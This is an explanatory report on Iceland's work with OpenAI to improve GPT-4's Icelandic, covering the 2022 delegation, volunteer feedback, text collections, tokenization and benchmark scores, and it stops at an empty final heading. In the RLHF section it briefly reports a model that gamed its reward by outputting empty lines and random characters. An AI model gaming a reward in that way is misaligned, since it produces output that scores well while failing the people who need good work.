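# Iceland's work with OpenAI on Icelandic in GPT-4, and how it was received

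## How Iceland came to work with OpenAI

In early 2023, about 40 volunteers in Iceland helped the American company OpenAI train its artificial intelligence model GPT-4 to write better Icelandic. Miðeind, a language technology company in Reykjavík, assembled and led the volunteers. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and that day the Icelandic government announced the work as a partnership between Iceland and OpenAI. The partnership grew out of a trip in May 2022, when Iceland's President, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, took a delegation to American technology companies to ask them to support Icelandic.

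### A language of 350,000 speakers

About 350,000 people speak Icelandic. Most Icelanders also know English or another second language, and many of them fear that English will take over digital life. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, lists several pressures on the language: children spend much of their time on English-language media and games, more residents speak no Icelandic, tourism has surged, and new interactive technology works mainly in English. *Government of Iceland*, OpenAI's own account of the project, says Icelandic could face "de facto extinction" in a few generations if it stops being the country's default language. Neither text gives figures on how fast English is spreading (the ministry cites a 2018 newspaper article), so they are better evidence of Iceland's motive than of a trend.

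Icelanders were protecting their vocabulary long before they worked with OpenAI. A government department coins native words for new things so that people don't have to borrow foreign ones. The word for a computer, *tölva*, means roughly "number prophetess". Having a native word for computers does little for Icelandic, though, if they work only in English.

In 2014 the Icelandic parliament, Alþingi, unanimously passed a resolution on the status of Icelandic in the digital age. By 2018 the government had a funded plan, the Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023. Language technology is software that handles speech or writing, from spelling checkers to voice assistants. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' plan for the next round, lists what the first programme set out to build: large collections of Icelandic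 text, matching texts in Icelandic and English, voice recordings, a spelling and grammar checker, programs that convert speech to text and text to speech, and an open engine for translating between Icelandic and English. Members of the public gave thousands of hours of recorded speech through a website, in a campaign with the President as patron. The state paid the full cost of designated core projects, and companies that built products on Icelandic language technology could apply to recover half their eligible development costs.

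The government also decided to publish everything under permissive licences, which let anyone use the data and code for free, including in commercial products. A foreign company that wanted to add Icelandic to its software could therefore start with much of the material it needed.

The ministry gave the job of running the Programme to Almannarómur, a private non-profit that serves as Iceland's language technology centre. Almannarómur signed the contracts and monitored the work, while SÍM, a consortium of universities, institutions and companies, did the research and programming. Three foreign experts reviewed the consortium's progress reports before Almannarómur paid for anything.

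### Why local software was not enough

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions word by word. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, describes two stages of training. The model first learned to predict the next word in documents from the internet and licensed collections. OpenAI then adjusted the model's behaviour using people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

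Most of the text in the first stage is in English and a few other major languages. A model therefore has far fewer examples to learn from in a language with little digital text, which researchers call a low-resource language, and it makes more mistakes there in both grammar and facts. In an example from OpenAI, the older model GPT-3 gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name as "Donaldi Kjáni", or Donaldi the Fool, and ChatGPT answered that the name is the same as in English. GPT-4 correctly gave the name Icelanders use, Andrés Önd.

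Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs concedes in its 2024 plan that the importance of such models "far exceeded" what the Programme's earlier plan had assumed. Another difficulty was that Icelanders mostly use phones, operating systems and applications made by foreign companies, and a good Icelandic speech recogniser in a public code repository does not help someone whose phone does not use it. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, then the head of Almannarómur, told OpenAI that gathering data and building software at home was not enough, and that Iceland had to "get our language into the software and applications people use every day".

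The linguist Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson (2022) presented both parts of this policy at a European language technology conference in June 2022. He said that small languages need dedicated public programmes, because their markets are too small to sustain the technology, and that the products of the big international companies must also work with small languages. A government can run its own programmes, but it depends on those companies to support its language in their products, and they have little commercial reason to care about 350,000 speakers. The best it can do is reduce the cost of the work and ask them to do it.

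In 2023, a government steering group consulted companies, universities and public bodies and found that they disagreed over whether Iceland should keep building its own systems from scratch or adapt foreign technology, which might cost less and work better. The group proposed both spending at least 100 million Icelandic krónur a year on core projects at home from 2024 to 2026 and lobbying foreign companies more systematically.

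### The visit of May 2022

The President flew to California on 15 May 2022. The Office of the President of Iceland's *Forseti til Bandaríkjanna* (2022), a press release from the next day, gives the purpose of the trip: to convince the companies that Icelandic needed a place in the newest language technology, so that people could speak Icelandic to computers and devices. The release lists five people who went with the President:

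- Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, the minister of culture and business affairs
- Halldór Benjamín Þorbergsson, head of the main employers' association
- Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir of Almannarómur
- Jón Guðnason, head of the artificial intelligence centre at Reykjavík University
- Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, the founder of Miðeind

MIT News reported that about a dozen officials, business leaders and scholars accompanied the President at the last stop of the trip, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The government later wrote that "ministers" had made the trip, though the President's office listed only one.

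The delegation was scheduled to meet Apple and Meta on Monday 16 May, the chief executive of OpenAI on Tuesday, and Amazon and Microsoft on Thursday, after a Nordic innovation conference in Seattle. According to the ministry, the delegation planned to show each company the data and software that Iceland had built, demonstrate how easily the company could add Icelandic to its products, and offer to help.

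OpenAI was unlike the other four companies on this list, which sold products or ran services that Icelanders already used every day. The stated aim of talking to one's devices also suited Apple and Amazon much better than a company whose main product generated text. ChatGPT, which made OpenAI famous, came out six months later. Alfreðsdóttir's remarks that week, as reported in Iceland Monitor's *Exciting times ahead* (2022), were about Apple, where the delegation had heard the encouraging comment, though not a commitment, that few nations were ahead of Iceland in developing language technology.

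The joint work came out of the meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs calls the most successful of the trip. The ministry wrote in March 2024 that Icelandic had a prominent place in some of the other companies' recent products but was missing from others, and that it hoped for a relationship with Google like the one with OpenAI.

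OpenAI presents the partnership as a way to make GPT-4 useful in a new part of the world and as a step towards resources that could help other low-resource languages. According to the ministry, OpenAI had a more specific aim, which was to estimate how much effort it takes to get a large language model to understand and write a language with few speakers. Icelandic suited that purpose well because it has few speakers but had clean text collections with clear licences, and a local company that could judge the results. The ministry credits the Programme's data with a key role in giving Icelandic an advantage over other small languages. However, the ministry is judging its own spending, and a head of state's request in person may have mattered as much.

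The published accounts don't cover the roughly nine months between the May meeting and the training. On 14 March 2023 the government wrote that the volunteers had been working for "the past few weeks". By then OpenAI had spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour, so the Icelandic work probably came late in the model's preparation.

### Who did what

The President and the government provided access and publicity. A President can ask for an hour with the heads of Apple or Microsoft, which a small software company from Reykjavík would not ordinarily get. The government had also paid for most of the data that the delegation went to show, and it made the official announcement in 2023.

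Almannarómur, which had led the Programme that the data came from, took the lead in approaching the companies. The President's office referred journalists with questions about the 2022 trip to its own staff and to Guðmundsdóttir. She also spoke for the project afterwards, in the government's announcement and on OpenAI's page.

Þorsteinsson, then chief executive of Miðeind, put together the team of 40 volunteers, who rated and corrected GPT-4's answers in Icelandic. The company later built tests of the model's Icelandic and reported the technical problems it found to OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the model and ran the training. Miðeind could send it corrected answers but could not change the model.

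Accounts of the project differ on who OpenAI's partner was. OpenAI titled its page "Government of Iceland" and credits the President with the initiative. In May 2023, a year after the meeting in California, Altman told a US Senate hearing that "we worked with the government of Iceland" to make sure the model included Icelandic, according to Fox News' *Language and cultural inclusivity for chatbots 'very important' to OpenAI's mission*. Miðeind's launch-day headline, listed in its *Fréttir og greinar*, reads in translation "Miðeind in collaboration with OpenAI on GPT-4". The 2024 paper from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs refers on its cover to Iceland's collaboration with OpenAI, but its text describes a collaboration between Miðeind and OpenAI.

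The two descriptions are compatible, since the state made the introduction and the company did the work. The ministry's wording describes the training more exactly, because "Government of Iceland" could suggest that officials directed or checked what the volunteers taught the model, and none of these accounts describes an official doing so. Altman's word "included" could also mislead. GPT-3 and ChatGPT could already use Icelandic to some extent, as the government acknowledged, so the project improved a weak existing ability.

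### The launch on 14 March 2023

On launch day, OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), had a section headed "Built with GPT-4" for organisations that had worked with the company on products. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Set to Power Duolingo Max, Khan Academy* named six early users: the language-learning company Duolingo, the online school Khan Academy, Be My Eyes (an app that assists people with impaired sight), the bank Morgan Stanley, the payments company Stripe, and the government of Iceland, which was using the model to preserve the country's language. Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023) put Iceland's government among GPT-4's "early customers". The term fits Iceland less well than it fits Morgan Stanley, because Icelandic volunteers were contributing labour to the model. Neither OpenAI's page on Iceland nor the government's announcement mentions a contract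 or a payment in either direction.

That announcement, the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, traced the cooperation to the meeting with Altman the previous spring. It described the Icelandic work as one of six special development projects that OpenAI was running in connection with the release, and the only one about a nation's language. The press also reported six early users, probably the same six. If so, the others were companies and charities building services on GPT-4, while Iceland's project was trying to change the model itself.

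The government's largest claim was that Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in GPT-4's development phase. The claim does not appear on OpenAI's page on Iceland, and its meaning depends on what counts as development. GPT-4 had learned from text in many other languages, and before the release OpenAI tested it on exam questions in 26 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili. The claim makes sense if it means that Icelandic was the first language besides English for which OpenAI set up a dedicated project with native speakers, which only OpenAI could confirm.

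The government ended its announcement with an invitation to an open meeting, "The Future answers in Icelandic", on Monday 20 March at Gróska, an innovation centre in Reykjavík. The agenda covered the results of the Language Technology Programme, its next steps, and a fuller presentation of the work with OpenAI. OpenAI was to send Anna Adeola Makanju, its head of public policy, and Angela Jiang, a product manager.

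## How volunteers and text collections improved GPT's Icelandic

In early 2023, Miðeind's volunteers rated and corrected GPT-4's answers to improve its Icelandic. OpenAI later gained access to a very large amount of Icelandic text and used it in newer models. The text probably improved GPT's grammar more than the ratings did, though OpenAI has published no experiment that separates their effects.

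### What the volunteers did

OpenAI describes a short routine, which the volunteers repeated for each example:

1. A volunteer gave GPT-4 a prompt, meaning a question or an instruction.
2. GPT-4 produced four possible answers, or completions.
3. The volunteer chose the best of the four.
4. The volunteer edited that answer into an ideal one.
5. OpenAI used the resulting data to train the model further.

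This routine produces two kinds of data. Picking the best of four answers gives three comparisons, because the volunteer preferred that answer to each of the other three. Ranking all four would give six comparisons but takes longer. The model can also learn to imitate the edited answer directly.

For grammar, editing the answers is more useful than choosing between them. If all four answers contain mistakes, choosing can only teach the model which mistakes people mind least, because the correct forms are missing until someone writes them in.

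### How a model learns from people's choices

The volunteers' routine is part of RLHF, the second stage of GPT-4's training, but OpenAI has not published how it used the Icelandic data. The best guide is an earlier project, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. The project turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, in three steps.

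In the first step, paid contractors wrote ideal answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The Icelandic volunteers' edited answers could have served the same purpose.

In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For each pair of answers, the training tries to make this quantity small:

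loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers have the same score, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Because only the difference between scores matters, the model learns which of two Icelandic sentences is better, but both may still be incorrect.

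In the third step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version that came out of the first step. Without enough restraint, a model can learn to produce bad text that scores well. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) reports that in early attempts to apply RLHF to summaries of Icelandic court rulings, the model earned high scores by producing empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings.

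OpenAI's usual contractors could not have done this work for Icelandic. Ouyang and colleagues report that at least 96% of their data was in English, and Icelandic is not among the other languages they list. Their contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A translation may show whether an answer is relevant, but it can hide grammatical errors, since an Icelandic sentence with the wrong endings can translate into correct English.

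### One answer, correction by correction

OpenAI published one example of a corrected answer. The prompt asked, in Icelandic, whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in a pram. GPT-4 answered that they do, especially in spring and summer, that many parents think the air is good for them, and that parents should watch the weather. The editor corrected the language without changing the content.

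Icelandic nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and an adjective changes its form to match the noun's gender, number and case. Most of the corrections concern this kind of agreement.

| GPT-4's version | Corrected version | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| fersk hrein vindur | ferskur hreinn vindur | *Vindur* (wind) is masculine, but "fresh" and "clean" had feminine forms |
| séu góðir | sé góður | The verb and the adjective "good" were plural; the editor made them singular |
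| auki | að auki | The Icelandic for "in addition" is two words |
| rolegri | rólegri | The word for "calmer" has *ó*, which is a different letter from *o* |

The second correction is debatable. The full subject, "outdoor air and fresh clean wind", joins a neuter noun to a masculine one, and such a pair usually takes the neuter plural, *séu góð*. The editor instead matched the verb and adjective to the nearer noun, but GPT-4's masculine plural was wrong by either standard.

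The corrected version still contains a mistake. Its last sentence advises parents to make sure that the child is *nægur klætt*, which OpenAI translates as "enough dressed". *Nægur* is the masculine form of an adjective meaning "sufficient", but the word for "the child" is neuter. Changing the gender would not fix the sentence, because it needs an adverb, as in *nógu vel klætt*, "well enough dressed". If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on this answer as an ideal one, it was teaching the model an error. One mistake is weak evidence about the volunteers' work as a whole, but it is a good reason to have a second person check each answer. OpenAI does not say whether anyone did.

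OpenAI presents the example under the heading "Room for improvement", just after stating that one round of RLHF was complete. GPT-4 apparently still made elementary grammatical agreement mistakes after that round.

### 300,000 examples and 100 examples

Miðeind had tried to teach Icelandic to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson's team fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, on 300,000 chosen examples in Icelandic, but the results were disappointing. OpenAI says that RLHF, by contrast, "produces results with just 100 examples", and concludes that the process would be easier to repeat for other languages with little digital text.

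This comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because both changed. GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3, and OpenAI describes it as much better at Icelandic than GPT-3.5, the model that came between them. Þorsteinsson attributed the failure to the model, saying that the ability to write correct Icelandic "just wasn't there with GPT-3". A fair test would apply both methods to the same model, with the same number of examples. OpenAI also doesn't define "results", so the 100 examples might have produced anything from a small change in style to a real gain in grammar.

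The whole process also probably needed more than 100 examples, since Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for their reward model alone. GPT-4 had probably already learned from human feedback in other languages, mainly English, and the Icelandic examples built on that. Research on other models makes this plausible. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that a few dozen examples in several languages made models better at following instructions, even in languages not included in the examples. But a model that follows Icelandic instructions can still get word endings wrong.

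The closest evidence on grammar is less encouraging. Harðarson and colleagues trained two fairly small open models to summarise Icelandic court rulings, then trained them further on people's preferences between summaries. The extra training made the summaries more accurate as legal texts but did not significantly improve the Icelandic. A lawyer ranked five versions of the models on 25 rulings. The version with RLHF came first, with an average rank of 2.20, compared with 2.36 for the same model without it. The study was small and relied mostly on one lawyer's judgement, and GPT-4 might respond differently to such training.

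OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 also suggest that RLHF adds little knowledge and mostly changes how a model uses what it has. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Multiple-choice exams do not, however, test how well a model writes.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training a model to give helpful answers in Norwegian. Training on the model's own answers kept its Norwegian more fluent than training on machine-translated examples did. The Icelandic volunteers also worked from GPT-4's own answers, which was probably wiser than translating English ones. However, the Norwegian method preserves fluency that a model already has, and GPT-4's Icelandic was not yet fluent.

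The first round was only meant to estimate how much effort a small language needs. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs doesn't say what the estimate was, but the next phase relied on far more material than 40 people could write.

### From ratings to text

According to the ministry, by September 2024 OpenAI had access to more than four billion words of good Icelandic text and to tests for measuring its models' Icelandic. The ministry writes that OpenAI first used the text to improve GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and then used it in all later models up to September 2024. Miðeind announced in an article headline on 14 November 2023 that GPT-4 was now much better at Icelandic with the company's help.

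The corrected answer about prams is 60 words long, so 100 answers of that length would total 6,000 words. The text collection is more than 600,000 times larger than that.

This should matter most for grammar. Icelandic has three genders, two numbers and four cases, so an adjective has 24 combinations in its basic declension alone, although some share a form. No team of volunteers could write examples for every adjective, let alone every noun and verb, but most forms of common words appear many times in four billion words of ordinary text.

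Harðarson and colleagues tested how training on Icelandic text affected Llama 2, an open model trained mostly on English. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On Icelandic legal text, Llama 2's perplexity was 9.3. It fell to 5.0 after further training on a tenth of the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, a large national text collection. Training on court rulings then lowered perplexity to about 3 for both the original model and the one trained on the corpus, so the kind of text may matter as much as the amount. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so a model with a lower score may still make mistakes when it writes Icelandic.

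The Gigaword Corpus cannot account for all four billion words. It had a little over 2.5 billion in October 2025, according to *Söfnun málgagna fyrir máltækni á Íslandi* (Steingrímsson, 2025), a talk on collecting Icelandic language data. Much of the rest probably came from the web. There may not be much more text to find. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which describes a set of newer Icelandic models, lists about nine billion tokens of training text from all its sources, but tokens are often shorter than words, and many of the same documents appear in more than one source.

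When work on the Gigaword Corpus began in 2015, the target was 500 million words. The compilers intended it for dictionaries, linguistic research and speech recognition, and Steingrímsson points out that they did not mention models that generate text among their original reasons. There have since been disputes over copyright.

It is not clear from the ministry's account how much the text contributed. OpenAI had access to four billion words but may have filtered out much of the collection before training. GPT-4 Turbo also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, which may explain some or all of the improvement in its Icelandic.

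### Rare letters and expensive words

Miðeind also found problems in how OpenAI's models read and wrote Icelandic. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training begins, the developer fixes the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, which favours pieces that are common in the training text. Because that text is mostly English, English words tend to get their own tokens while Icelandic words are split into fragments.

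Take *orðhluta*, a form of the Icelandic for "word part". The Government of Iceland's *Íslenska aðferðin*, the Icelandic version of the ministry's paper, uses it to illustrate how a word divides into *orð* and *hluta*. That makes two tokens, provided the vocabulary contains both pieces. If it didn't, the model might need four, such as *or*, *ð*, *hl* and *uta*. (This second division is hypothetical, and a real model might split the word differently.)

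OpenAI charges software developers by the token, as *GlotScript* (2023) notes, so a word that takes four tokens instead of two costs twice as much. The computation increases even more, because models usually relate every token in a text to the others. The ministry explains that this work is typically proportional to the square of the text's length in tokens, so doubling the tokens roughly quadruples it.

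In the OpenAI forum discussion *All languages are NOT created (tokenized) equal*, a user reported that "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" took 9 tokens in English and 22 in Icelandic with the GPT-3 tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. On those figures, Icelandic would cost about two and a half times as much, though one sentence is a tiny sample. The user wondered whether Iceland's cooperation with OpenAI would lower the Icelandic count.

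A larger vocabulary is the obvious remedy. *GPT-SW3* (2023) describes a Nordic language model whose developers chose a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, more than GPT-3 had, specifically to help smaller languages such as Icelandic. OpenAI's vocabularies have grown too. *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) gives about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has 200,019.

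The ministry gives Miðeind some credit for this last change. The company's experiments had shown that the models needed better support for rare letters and more efficient tokens, and the ministry says the resulting exchanges with OpenAI's developers helped improve later models, especially GPT-4o. The paper doesn't name the letters, but Icelandic has several that English lacks, including *þ*, *ð* and *æ*. Miðeind's reports may well have helped, but OpenAI had other reasons to act, since the same problem affects languages with hundreds of millions of speakers, such as Hindi.

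Languages still compete for space in a larger vocabulary. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the vocabulary at GPT-4o's size but gave more weight to 44 languages that had been doing badly. The new version beat GPT-4o's tokenizer on 33 more languages and lost its lead on 8 others, including Finnish, Polish and Swedish.

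### Advice for other languages

In *The Icelandic Approach*, the ministry turned this experience into advice for other language communities. It recommends that they:

- begin with a realistic assessment of the language data, people and money they have, and look for funding outside the market if the market is small
- build their own collection of web text and clean it thoroughly, because poor text can make a model worse and good filtering requires knowledge of the language
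- assemble a collection of better text in many genres, and invest in software that turns scanned pages into digital text
- publish the data under permissive licences, as Iceland did
- write tests that are hard enough to expose a model's weaknesses, some by adapting English tests and others about the community's own language and culture
- check models for bias, such as a tendency to put Icelandic adjectives for bad character traits in the feminine

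The ministry wants a shared collection of example instructions and answers in many languages, but the steps do not include rating a model's answers, the work that began the partnership.

The paper also describes a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland, whose members worried about lost sales and about models imitating their style. Authors can contribute book manuscripts, which the Programme cuts into fragments of about 500 words and shuffles. By default, it leaves out the authors' names. A model can then learn from literary Icelandic with much less risk of reproducing a whole book.

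Much of the ministry's advice depends on AI developers. It asks them to state how much text, and what kind, would make a real difference to a model, which a small community can hardly find out for itself. It also wants them to share their filtering methods and report a combined score that rewards a model for performing evenly across languages. Even with that help, the ministry says, it "remains to be seen" whether the leading models can adequately support every language. It still advises communities to collect what text they can, because even a small collection helps to preserve a language and may be more useful once researchers find ways to train models with less data.

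## What tests showed about GPT's Icelandic

GPT's Icelandic improved a great deal between 2022 and 2025. On a test of word endings that Miðeind built, the share of forms OpenAI's models got right rose from 39% to 95%. Models from Google and Anthropic, which had no part in the partnership, did as well or better on several tests, so the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from Iceland's work with OpenAI.

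### OpenAI's evidence at launch

OpenAI compared three models on Donald Duck's Icelandic name. It also asked GPT-4 similar questions in Icelandic and English. When asked in Icelandic how many people sit in parliament, GPT-4 answered that Alþingi has 63 members. When asked in English "How many parliamentarians are there?", it replied that this depended on the country and gave figures for Britain, Canada, India and Australia.

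GPT-4 used the language of the question to infer where the person lived, which is useful to Icelanders. But OpenAI chose these examples and printed one answer to each. A model can answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next, and a company launching a product has an incentive to print the good answer. OpenAI also didn't show how GPT-3.5 answered the parliament question, so the example isn't evidence of improvement. OpenAI does admit on the page that GPT-4 still made grammatical errors, got facts about Icelandic culture wrong and wrote "translationese", Icelandic that follows English wording too closely.

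OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 includes a more systematic test. OpenAI used a Microsoft program to translate MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, into other languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 76.5% in Icelandic. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 70.1% in English, so GPT-4 did better in Icelandic than GPT-3.5 did in English. But GPT-4 scored higher in Latvian (80.9%), Swahili (78.5%) and Welsh (77.5%) than in Icelandic, and OpenAI described no volunteer project for any of those three languages.

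Some of the marks lost in Icelandic may be due to errors in the machine translation. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined 28 questions from a different machine translation of MMLU into Icelandic and judged fewer than 10% of them to be sound. The exam is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't test writing.

### Miðeind's inflection test

Miðeind wrote a test of the skill that GPT-4 most obviously lacked. The model receives an adjective and a noun and must give both in all four cases, singular and plural. One of the published examples is *palestínskur fréttavefur*, "Palestinian news website":

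| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | palestínskur fréttavefur | palestínskir fréttavefir |
| Accusative | palestínskan fréttavef | palestínska fréttavefi |
| Dative | palestínskum fréttavef | palestínskum fréttavefjum |
| Genitive | palestínsks fréttavefjar | palestínskra fréttavefja |

The adjective and the noun take different endings, and the model has to get both right. It must also add a *j* to this noun before some endings (*fréttavefjar*) but not others (*fréttavefir*). In other pairs the vowels change, as when *vara*, "product", becomes *vöru* in the accusative.

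Miðeind's *IcelandicEval*, the program that generates the test, takes words from a national database of Icelandic word forms and sorts them into three groups by how often they occur in Icelandic text. It then pairs adjectives and nouns at random, which produces phrases like *refsiverð stjörnuleit*, "punishable star search". Such a phrase is unlikely to be in a model's training text, so the model has to apply the rules. The test has 100 pairs in each group, and the words in the hardest group are so rare that even the individual words may not be in the training text.

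Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson of Miðeind submitted the test to OpenAI's public collection, under the username vthorsteinsson (2023), in *Added Icelandic inflection eval; JsonMatch eval function*. He wrote that native speakers can inflect such phrases without much effort, even when they don't know the words, but that GPT-4 could not do so reliably, "even though GPT-4 was uniquely trained by RLHF in the language". OpenAI accepted only tests that GPT-4 failed, and warned that it would probably reject any on which the model scored above 90%. It added the Icelandic test on 27 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's launch. Vilhjálmur's account is strong evidence that the volunteers' work had not fixed GPT-4's grammar, because he had organised that work.

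### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Miðeind uses the same 300 pairs on its *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, a public ranking of models on six Icelandic tests. The table gives the inflection scores and scores on a test in which the model must classify each of 200 sentences by whether it contains a grammatical error.

| Model | Company | Inflection (%) | Spotting errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 39.1 | 52.0 |
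| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 87.8 | 68.0 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 95.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 88.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 90.8 | 71.5 |

The inflection scores are consistent with counting each of the 2,400 forms separately (300 pairs with eight forms each). On that count, GPT-4 Turbo got 561 forms wrong and GPT-5 got 115. A score of zero is hard to get because some forms are identical. On the five example pairs that Þorsteinsson published, a model that repeated the phrase it was given would get 7 of 40 forms right.

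The original GPT-4 matters most for judging the volunteers' work, but its score is uncertain. One version of GPT-4 probably scored about 51% on inflection. The leaderboard entry with that score also has a result on a test of Icelandic culture that matches the lowest Miðeind's researchers published for any GPT-4 version, but the match doesn't show which version it was. A rise from 51% to GPT-4 Turbo's 77% would fit Miðeind's announcement of 14 November 2023 that GPT-4's Icelandic had improved. But OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and the 77% may belong to one from 2024.

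Iceland's ministry for universities, industry and innovation relied on the same test a year later. Its report on the economic opportunities of AI, *Efnahagsleg tækifæri gervigreindar á Íslandi* (2024), reproduced a chart from Miðeind as evidence that GPT had become much better at inflecting Icelandic.

The later scores may overstate how well the models handle Icelandic, because the test and its answers have been public since October 2023 and OpenAI's terms for submissions let it use the data to improve its products. A model trained on the answers would score well without being equally good with other words. There is no evidence that this happened, and the licence allows any company to train on the test.

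The other tests on the leaderboard vary in quality. Ingimundarson and colleagues had three people with training in Icelandic linguistics check samples from five of the six. They found no severely flawed questions in a test of common sense that people had translated and adapted. In a machine-translated science test, they judged only 55% of the sample fully sound. One of its questions credits the process for killing bacteria in milk to "Louis Guðmundsson", because the translation gave Louis Pasteur an Icelandic surname. In a reading test, a correct answer that should have been the country Turkey appeared as *kalkúnn*, the bird. They did not check the sixth, the inflection test, although its answers are easier to verify than most.

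### A test written by linguists

Linguists at the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies wrote a grammar test by hand that covers more than inflection, with 1,160 questions on 19 topics. Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson (2025), in *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models*, gave it to 13 models, most of them in October 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 77.2%, followed by GPT-4o with 72.6% and Claude 3 Opus with 71.9%. GPT-4 scored 63.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 62.3%.

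These scores are less impressive than they look, because 962 of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. On some topics, models did worse than that. In *María er góður bílstjóri*, "María is a good driver", the adjective has to be masculine because the word for "driver" is masculine, even though María is a woman. GPT-4o answered 39.8% of the questions about this kind of agreement correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55.7%. GPT-4o did far better when the adjective came after the verb, as in "these films are very enjoyable", answering 96.4% correctly, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4.

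Surprisingly, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4, even though it was the first model that OpenAI improved with the large Icelandic text collection. This is mostly because Turbo lost more on one topic than it gained on another. On 280 questions about whether a compound noun is well formed, GPT-4 got 166 right and Turbo only 108. On 150 questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-4 got 85 right and Turbo 126. On the remaining 730 questions they were almost level, with 483 right for GPT-4 and 489 for Turbo.

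So the extra text had no clear effect on this test. That doesn't contradict the inflection scores, because most of the linguists' questions test whether a model can judge Icelandic, and few require it to write any. The instructions were also in English, and the linguists acknowledge that different wording might have produced better answers. In one part of the test, models had to supply the past tense of invented verbs, which they could not have memorised. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each got 20% of these right, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got 40%, but there were only 20 questions.

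### Icelandic culture and history

OpenAI wrote that the volunteers were also training GPT-4 in cultural knowledge. *WikiQA-IS* (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of knowledge with 2,000 questions about Icelandic culture and history. Four of the paper's five authors work at Miðeind. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the questions and answers, mostly from Icelandic Wikipedia, and an Icelandic linguistics graduate reviewed them and corrected most. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers as poor, fair or excellent, for zero, half or full marks. Its grades agreed closely with those of human graders on a sample of 200 answers.

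The models did much worse on these questions than on grammar. Versions of GPT-4 scored between 23.8% and 31.0%, GPT-4o scored 38.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.7%. On 761 of the questions, none of the 30 models gave an excellent answer. Almost half of the questions on which every model scored zero were about people, whose names seldom appear in training text. In Miðeind's later figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5, 52.7% to 45.8%, even though one OpenAI model generated the questions and another graded the answers.

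The volunteers could hardly have changed these scores much. A corrected answer about babies sleeping outdoors teaches a model that one custom, but not who founded a particular school or newspaper, which it has to learn from text.

Before the human review, Arnardóttir and colleagues ran all of GPT-4 Turbo's drafts through a program that corrects spelling and grammar. It changed 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers, and the researchers say the model had particular trouble with the endings of nouns and adjectives. The program may have made some unnecessary changes, so these are not exact error rates. Still, GPT-4 Turbo needed correcting too often to be ready to write for the public without an editor.

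### Translating from English

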